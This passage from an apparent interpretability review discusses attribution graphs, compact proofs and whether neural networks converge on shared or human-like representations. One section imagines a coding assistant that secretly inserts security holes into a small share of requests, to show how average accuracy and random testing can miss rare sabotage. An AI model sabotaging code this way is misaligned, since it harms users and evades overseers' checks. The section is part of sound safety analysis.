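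They drew the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and whose arrows show how strongly one node affects another. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on its error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that passes through no error nodes. It is usually lower because the shares multiply across steps, so four steps that are each 95% complete give only about 81%.

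In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with fixing the number for each layer. These scores measure influence within the graph, so a replacement score of 0.8 does not mean that the features alone would give the right answer 80% of the time.

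Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers have to cut it down. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58.

The last step, grouping related features, is done by hand. In another acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one "supernode". They tried to automate this grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic procedure, and it scores graphs by how much influence passes through grouped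 features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much their finished diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a prompt as arithmetic. The completeness figures therefore describe only the graphs, and nobody knows how much is lost in the published diagrams.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original network. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 for 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the units. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information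 from one word to another, which is a large part of what a transformer does.

### Why 99.9% can be too little

Suppose a coding assistant handles a million requests and inserts a security hole in 1,000 of them. The description "it writes the code that the user asked for" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every security hole. An equally accurate description that made its 1,000 mistakes at random would miss only about one of the holes. Only the second description would help someone worried about sabotage.

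Random testing doesn't reliably expose the problem. A tester who checks 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of seeing none of the holes. If the assistant instead inserted a hole in one of every 100,000 requests, that chance would be 99%. Average loss barely reflects rare failures here, as with the bottleneck. A splice that raised the loss by 3 on each sabotaged request and left the others unchanged would raise the average by 0.003.

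Comparing only the most likely outputs also misses differences in the less likely ones. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a language model's computation can reproduce the probabilities of its most likely tokens. But a dangerous output may be unlikely in any one response and still occur regularly in a system with millions of users.

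The obvious answer is to test descriptions on inputs chosen to break them, but none of the language-model results above come from a search for such inputs. Ameisen and colleagues took only a small step in that direction by removing easy prompts. Large and small autoencoders fail on mostly the same passages, so researchers may be able to find difficult inputs with a small one, which takes less compute.

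### Compact proofs

A proof can cover the worst case without anyone having to find it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such guarantees for 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

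Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so for the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention. Near ties therefore leave the least room for error.

They then turned this explanation into programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover, the program assumes the values that would reduce accuracy the most. They used the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of proof length. A better explanation should prove a higher minimum accuracy at the same length, or the same minimum with a shorter proof.

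| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only certain simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of how the network works. The second uses the mathematical fact that if one of these networks is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The third avoids checking those related inputs one by one, but it has to bound separately some parts of the network that work together.

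The networks were equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee fell, in the worst cases to about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small errors that look like noise. They found quite good approximations for each of the matrices that a network multiplies together, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a short description could predict a network's behavior very well without supporting a useful guarantee.

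The explanation may also fail when all four numbers are small, because the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Such inputs make up roughly 0.01% of the total and all lie in one corner of the input space, much like the assistant's security holes. A random test of 1,000 inputs would probably miss them, but a proof has to account for them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any causal explanation, because they score its accuracy and simplicity together. But Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because they could not check every case for longer ones. They left MLPs and larger models to future work, and suggested that estimates of typical behaviour might have to replace worst-case guarantees.

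### The loss between a feature and its explanation

On the second of the four views, one must choose what a summary should predict before measuring what it loses. The experiments support this, since pruned neurons predict outputs better than transcoders do but reconstruct activations worse. Similarly, the best one-bit summary of three bits depends on whether one wants their majority or their parity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that the scores have different denominators and test different things, so nobody can convert one into another or add them up to get the share of a network that remains unexplained.

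Most of these scores also evaluate only the features, not the phrases used to explain them. A network rewritten as 10 million features is not yet a description that a person can use, and replacing each feature with a phrase loses more information. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers every case where the feature is active, so it can score well on tests that mostly reward coverage, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature is active for every other use of the word.

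They measured this further loss in GPT-2 small. For each feature, a program wrote an explanation made of short token patterns with wildcards. They then replaced the real feature values with those the explanations predicted and let the network finish its computation. The resulting loss was lower than when they explained only pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline. Explanations in ordinary English would be more expressive, but in 2024 checking them for false positives took too much computation. Repeating the test on a current model with English explanations would come closest to measuring how much of its behaviour a reader could predict.

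## Whether separately trained networks form the same representations

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world determines which concepts are useful. If this is true, networks trained by different people on different data should represent things in much the same way.

Agreement between two language models is weak evidence for this claim. Both have probably trained on much of the same internet text, and both had to predict the next word, so they should agree even if concepts depend on what a network is trained to predict. Comparing a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text is a better test, and most of the recent dispute is about such pairs.

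### Two measures of similarity

Two networks may use different numbers of activations, and their activations have no predefined correspondence. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network arranges them.

Neighbour overlap (mKNN) depends only on which inputs are close together in each network. For each input, it measures the fraction of the k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among the k nearest in the other. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

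Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. One subtracts each network's average representation and then takes the inner product of every pair, which is large when two inputs differ from the average in the same way. If Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the inner products for inputs i and j in the two networks, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale.

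The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose three tiny networks each represent six words by a single number:

| Network | cat | dog | car | bus | oak | elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in the first network as in the second, so the two networks' overlap for k = 1 is 1. Their CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles and the trees have changed places. The first and third networks have a CKA of 0.87, because the words come in the same order and are spread over the same range. But in the third network "dog" is closest to "car", and "bus" to "oak", so the overlap is 0.33.

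Neither score means much without a baseline. If someone shuffled the words in one of these networks at random, each score would average 0.2, so the CKA of 0.25 is hardly better than chance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The dispute starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the pictures and sentences in the training data.

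"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a standard set of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than those that did badly. It then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions overlapped with the vision models' arrangement of the images. Vision models trained with captions overlapped more with the language models than other vision models did.

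The overlap scores were low, reaching at most 0.16 with ten neighbours per input, so an image and its caption shared on average fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether such scores reflect strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world made up of separate events, in which a picture and a word are just two names for the same event. The networks in this world learn to tell which observations tend to occur close together. Up to a constant, the inner product of two representations then approaches the pointwise mutual information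 of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log (P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)))

Suppose red and orange each appear in a tenth of all scenes and appear together in one scene in 25. That is four times as often as chance would predict, so their PMI is 2 bits. The PMI is the same whether one counts patches of colour or the words for them, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same inner products.

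The proof assumes that the names match one to one, and in reality they don't. A sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no equivalent picture, and a caption can't describe everything visible in a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that such differences limit how closely representations can align, and found that more detailed captions aligned better with the images. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that do many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. This matters for translation because narrow programs such as AlphaZero are among the most likely to have concepts that people lack.

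*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the underlying reality in the proposal is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. PMI resolves this for the idealised world, but there is no agreed answer for real networks.

### Scores that rise with size

Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise the similarity score between two networks even when their representations have no real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) worked out the size of this effect in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

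If two representations are unrelated, their expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.0098 regardless of layer width, so an overlap of 0.16 is well above chance.

CKA's chance level depends on width. It is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary, divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations that each vary in about 100 directions score about 0.10, and two that each vary in about 400 score about 0.39.

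A second problem is that deeper networks can score as more similar by chance. Researchers do not know in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

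Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, repeat the whole analysis including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as in the original study. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also found that inputs had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. They therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

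This is a setback for the stronger claim, though a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. Gröger and colleagues also say that similarity has no true scale to measure against, so their method can test for evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it.

### Larger collections of images

Even the remaining agreement on neighbours may reflect only broad similarities. Among about a thousand assorted pictures, a vision model and a language model might both match a photograph of a car to the same other vehicle only because the collection contains nothing closer. With a million pictures, the vision model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

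Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection in which the models look for neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap almost disappeared:

| Size of collection | Overlap, 1 neighbour | Overlap, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for a collection this large, so the networks have something in common. But networks that represent the same thing should agree on fine distinctions as well as broad ones. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models came much closer, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the test is not so strict that no two networks could pass it.

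When Koepke and colleagues fixed the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the overlap between images and text held steady as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, which is closer to a broad category than to a set of near matches. The original study used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so it too measured agreement on broad categories.

Another possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what a picture shows. One test of this used captions of up to 500 words, written by a language model for a standard set of labelled photographs. Longer captions raised the agreement between images and text, but the gains levelled off between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement was 83–92% of the level found between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances. Most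 of what the two kinds of model shared lay in the three strongest directions of variation.

The finer structure is very similar across language models, which indicates that it is not noise, but it is organised differently in vision models. Koepke and colleagues borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world. For translation, the findings suggest that broad categories will carry over between very different networks, while finer concepts will depend on the data each network learned from. This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support for categories as broad as "car" and "dog", but little for finer concepts.

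They also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models that included recent ones. The result depended on how they measured ability. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend at all. A forecast based on the earlier models was a worse predictor of the newer models' alignment with vision than guessing their average would have been. On two older tests that are closer to predicting the next word, the trend partly continued.

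Neighbour overlap partly reflects how many matches a collection contains, because many captions can fit one image and many images can fit one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added several captions for each image, the overlap fell, even after they changed the scoring to accept any caption that belonged to the right image. This result is stronger evidence against the measure than against the idea that the networks share representations.

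### Agreement on order but not on distance

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local agreement with global agreement. But neighbour overlap and CKA differ in a second way, because neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences.

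To compare the whole arrangement while ignoring distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. Across the same 204 pairs of models, it closely tracked neighbour overlap (a rank correlation of 0.968), and it also generally increased with model size. When distances were ignored, convergence therefore seemed to be global after all.

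They then brought distances back in gradually. Each shared link, or shared pair of neighbours, counted for less if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 5%, the link keeps about 95% of its weight when τ is 1, about 61% when τ is 0.1, and less than 1% when τ is 0.01. At those three settings, the average score for neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the score for trees fell by similar amounts.

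A stricter test can only lower the score, so some fall is unavoidable. The improvement with model size also faded as the tolerance tightened, which is more telling. It means that better models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but their agreement about how near those items are grows much less.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict mainly because they use tests of different strength. If two networks have the same distance between every pair of inputs, they must also have the same order of distances and the same neighbours for each input. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, squaring every distance in one network would leave each input's neighbours unchanged but could lower its CKA with the other network. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks agree in the strongest sense, but the main evidence for it is neighbour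 overlap, one of the weakest tests.

Their paper also casts doubt on the conclusions of the other three:

- **Spanning trees.** The link between an input and its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree. Such links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap for k = 1. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but showed no established trend with model size.
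- **Larger collections.** With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection tests agreement at shorter distances. At least part of the fall in overlap comes from this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues would accept as much, since fine distinctions were what they wanted to test, and pairs of the same kind survived the change much better.
- **Calibration.** The correction for chance can itself reverse a trend.

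For example, suppose a pair of small models has a best score of 0.50 and a chance threshold of 0.20, while a pair of larger models has 0.55 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.30/0.80, or 0.38, for the small pair and 0.20/0.65, or 0.31, for the larger pair, so calibration reverses their order. This would be right if chance explained the whole difference. But the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance level, and those need not be the layers where the two networks agree best.

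In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, CKA trended in the same direction before and after calibration. They reasonably conclude that global convergence remains an open question, though a trend toward convergence would not show that the networks already share a representation.

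### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Two networks can have the same concepts even when they place the same inputs at different distances from each other. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple mathematical model of learning. Two learners are trained on the same data with slightly different objectives, both of which reward distinguishing related inputs from unrelated ones. With enough data, the learners rank all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves still differ because each objective sets its own scale. Experiments on such simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks that fell outside the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of them.

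Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give an explanation in terms of attributes. They suppose that each input x has a short list of attributes, such as "animal" and "furry" for a dog, and that a network represents it as

f(x) = A · (z ⊙ m) + noise

The list z marks which attributes the input has and is the same for every network. The weights m multiply z entry by entry to set how much each attribute counts, and A gives each attribute a direction in the activations. Both m and A differ between networks. Dogs have more attributes in common with wolves than with buses, so two networks will usually both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a bus, but a network that gives a lot of weight to "tame" will put the dog and the wolf further apart.

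If the part of a representation that networks share is a list of concepts, it is much closer to what a translator needs than a similarity score. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many models and found that their features usually matched across image and text models better than the raw activations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. By the same reasoning, networks would agree least about things that rarely appear in their training data.

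*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for comparing representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that one hidden source generated all the data. Sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few of the source's components are active at a time. The success of these methods is encouraging for the idea of shared attributes but is not an independent test of it.

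### Similarity without learning or use

Usama and Chang (2026) report in *Convergence Without Understanding* that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. If networks become alike by learning about the same world, the trained models should have been more alike.

The size of this gap is uncertain, because the same paper gives averages of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models in its main comparisons. Untrained models can score high because a random network still tends to give similar activations to similar inputs, so two random networks will partly preserve the same pattern of similarities. Chance may also raise the score, since the study used only 800 problems and models of this kind have very wide layers. A high CKA between trained models is therefore not by itself a sign that they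 have learned the same thing. The same difficulty arose with powerful alignment maps, which found an algorithm in untrained networks.

The main part of the study compared 14 language models on questions about science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. The models' representations were more similar on questions that most models got wrong (average CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), the opposite of what would be expected if similarity reflected a shared grasp of reality. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics problems have few correct solution methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they offer this only as a guess made after seeing the results.

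They also divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

Another experiment tested whether the models share information about their own correctness. Probes trained on one model and applied to another were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared little of this information. They also made little use of what they shared, since deleting the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

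### Translating between networks directly

A more practical test is to feed one network's activations into another. Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of a second, with a learned linear map between them. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use what the first provides. Huh and colleagues review several successes:

- Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that a network trained to recognise objects could be joined to one trained to recognise places with good results. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.
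- Merullo and colleagues joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could describe pictures and answer questions about them.
- Moschella and colleagues did without a learned map by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. Part of a network trained on English then worked with part of another trained on French.

These results are stronger evidence than similarity scores in one respect, because they show that a second network can use the information. But a map trained for one task needs to preserve only what that task requires. A stitched network could describe pictures well even if the map lost most of the vision model's finer distinctions.

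All three methods also require at least some examples of inputs known to correspond. But vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, translates between different models' text embeddings without any passage for which both embeddings are known. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole passage of text. Vec2vec relies on cycle consistency: translating an embedding into the other model's form and back should return the original. This can work only if the two collections of embeddings have nearly the same shape, so that there is essentially one way to fit them together. Dar later proposed a simpler version that uses linear maps.

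A round trip can succeed even if the translation is wrong. Suppose four passages lie at the corners of a square in both models. A program that turns the square by 90 degrees before matching the corners will mistranslate all four, yet every distance will agree and every passage will return to its starting point. Thousands of real passages are unlikely to form such a regular shape, but small groups of closely related ones might be nearly interchangeable. The only sure check is to test the program on passages whose correct translations are known, and nobody has those for a concept that only a machine uses.

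Text embeddings are also easier to match, since models trained on the same kind of data form much more similar representations than models trained on different kinds. Other researchers have matched images with text without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues note that they did so in restricted settings, such as collections with only a hundred categories, and that these results do not extend to realistic image and text data.

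### From similar arrangements to shared concepts

If the distance between every pair of inputs were the same in two networks, one representation would be a rotation of the other. Any concept that appears as a direction in the first would then also be a direction in the second, and would be easy to translate. No pair of networks in these studies comes close to matching on every distance. Having the same neighbours for each input is much less useful for translation, because it gives no general rule for converting one network's activations into the other's.

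A low score does not rule out a shared concept either. Suppose that two networks each vary equally in 100 independent directions. One direction, identical in both networks, encodes whether a picture shows a waterbird, and the other 99 are unrelated across the two networks. With enough inputs, the networks' CKA would be only 0.01, but "waterbird" would translate perfectly. Natural latents likewise guarantee that particular concepts translate, without requiring two minds to be alike in everything else. The decline of global similarity scores therefore weakens the case for one universal representation more than the case for some universal concepts.

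High scores can overstate how similar two networks are, because rare failures barely change an average. If one network lacks a concept that matters for only one input in a thousand, the average overlap could still be 0.999.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more general philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that similarity between two networks cannot settle what either of them represents, drawing on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or dimly lit horse" and is always right. Finding the same pattern in a second brain would not help, because the same question would arise for both.

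The same ambiguity arises in language models when a probe might be tracking either the model's belief or its user's. Two models could have identical representations that both track the user's belief, and a researcher who took the match as confirmation that they track the model's own belief would be wrong about both. Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's meaning depends on its function, including what the rest of the system does with it. To apply this to a neural network, a researcher would intervene on the state in cases where the user is mistaken and test whether it affects later layers as the model's belief or as the user's.

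## Whether machine representations match human concepts

Every vision and language model could sort the world in the same way, but one that no person uses. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts otherwise, because one of its three claims is that natural abstractions are mostly the concepts people already have.

Researchers have to infer a person's concepts from similarity judgements or brain recordings, both of which vary from person to person. A model's score therefore means little unless it is compared with a ceiling, the score that other people would get on the same test.

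### The odd one out

In the most widely used test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the first two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but people might separate them when the third object is wine. The objects come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. The 2019 paper used answers for about 1.45 million triplets, or 0.13% of those possible.

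In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave the test to a wide range of vision networks. For each triplet, they found the two images with the most similar representations and counted the third as the network's answer. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. The best possible score was 67.2%, because people don't always agree with each other. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but less so for a knife, a table and a candelabra. If half of the people choose the knife, no answer can match more than half of them. The researchers who built the dataset had found this ceiling by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

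Networks that were better at recognising objects agreed with people hardly any more (a correlation of 0.099). Architecture and size also made little difference, but training data and objective mattered much more. Networks trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, agreed with people substantially better than those trained on the standard image collection.

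Muttenthaler and colleagues reduced some of the disagreement by adjusting the networks' representations with a linear map fitted to human answers. The map improved agreement on new images and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. This fits the idea that minds share many attributes but weight them differently, which Bangachev and colleagues proposed for pairs of networks. The concepts of food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but those of sports-related and royal objects were not.

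### The dimensions behind the judgements

Researchers can also infer the concepts behind the answers. They give each object a list of numbers, none negative and most of them zero, and adjust the lists until objects that people pair together have similar ones. This method recovered 66 dimensions from 4.7 million human answers. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists their names, including "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "tubular". Nobody chose these dimensions in advance, but people named them afterwards, and a label like "oriented or many things" suggests that they sometimes struggled.

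In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected the same kind of answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, two models now several generations old. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, each model's answers also yielded 66 stable, easily interpreted dimensions. These dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and to places.

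A human dimension and a network dimension can have the same name and still differ. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that human judgements of images depended mostly on meaning, while networks relied much more on visual properties. Even the network dimensions that resembled human ones matched them only approximately. For example, if a network dimension labelled "animal-related" partly responds to furry textures on green backgrounds, the label will be right for most photographs but wrong for a hairless cat on a sofa.

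*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The researchers used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit a human map of the same objects as closely as possible. The score was the share of the human map's variance that the fitted map reproduced. The number of parameters had little influence on the score. Models trained to follow instructions scored clearly higher than models trained only to predict text.

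Instruction training may produce that advantage by making a model's concepts more human, or it may just make the model better at answering in the required form. Studdiford and colleagues chose to test answers instead of activations so that people and models would take nearly the same test, but this makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

Human and model ratings can also agree on individual items but differ in how those items relate to one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of sentences, some of them sarcastic or full of slang. Models matched people's ratings fairly well, but they were worse at matching the overall pattern of similarities among sentences. On that measure, separate groups of people correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.85, while models in the second of the paper's two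 studies reached 0.55 to 0.75 on sarcasm and recent slang.

### Brain recordings

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In most of these studies, people and a language model received the same story. Researchers then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain recordings and measured how well its predictions correlated with the real signal. The ceiling on this correlation depends on how noisy the recordings are, so it differs between datasets, and there is no single figure comparable to the 67.2% for the odd-one-out test.

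Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, and in one the improvement was logarithmic, with each doubling in size adding about the same amount. But larger models usually have more activations per word, which gives the linear map more inputs to predict from. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Layer width causes much the same problem for CKA.

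Other results suggest that the match between language models and the brain is real but stops improving early in training. Merlin and Toneva controlled for word-level information and next-word prediction ability, and some alignment with the brain's language regions remained. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Instruction tuning improved the match by 6% on average in one study but made no significant difference in another that controlled for model size.

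López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic representation hypothesis, but that seems to me to overstate the evidence. If models matched brains because both were approaching the same representation of reality, the match should keep improving as models learn more about the world.

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares language models and brains across several languages. How well they matched depended more on the languages in a model's training data than on how similar the languages were in structure, although structural distance had some effect. In one region towards the back of the temporal lobe, the match was nearly the same for every combination of model and language. According to the paper, this suggests that the region encodes meaning independently of any particular language. However, people wrote all the training text,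 so the shared meanings could come from human habits of thought rather than from the world.

### Human and machine categories on one scale

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how efficiently people and models trade detail for compactness. They digitised three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They then grouped embeddings of the items from more than 40 language models using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, keeping each point as close as possible to the centre of its group.

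The groups resembled human categories. On a version of mutual information that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one, models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so size was not decisive. The match with human typicality ratings was weaker. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with how close an item such as "robin" was to its category name, "bird", in each model's embedding. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

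To compare people and models directly, they scored each set of categories by

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category provides about which item it is, and β was 1. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these support flexible reasoning.

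I doubt the score can support this conclusion. The formula needs a position for every item, and human categories don't provide one, so the distances presumably come from the models' embeddings. K-means picks the groups that make those distances small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 4 and seal at 5. The first term is 1 bit for any division into two pairs. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, for a total score of 1.25, while sorting them into birds and mammals scores 5. But if the positions followed human judgements, with robin at 0, penguin at 1, bat at 4 and seal at 5, birds and mammals would score 1.25 and the other pairing would score 5.

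The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest groups in a model's embedding, which the match of 0.55 already shows. The balance between the two terms is also somewhat arbitrary, because multiplying every position by 10 makes the second term 100 times larger but leaves the first unchanged.

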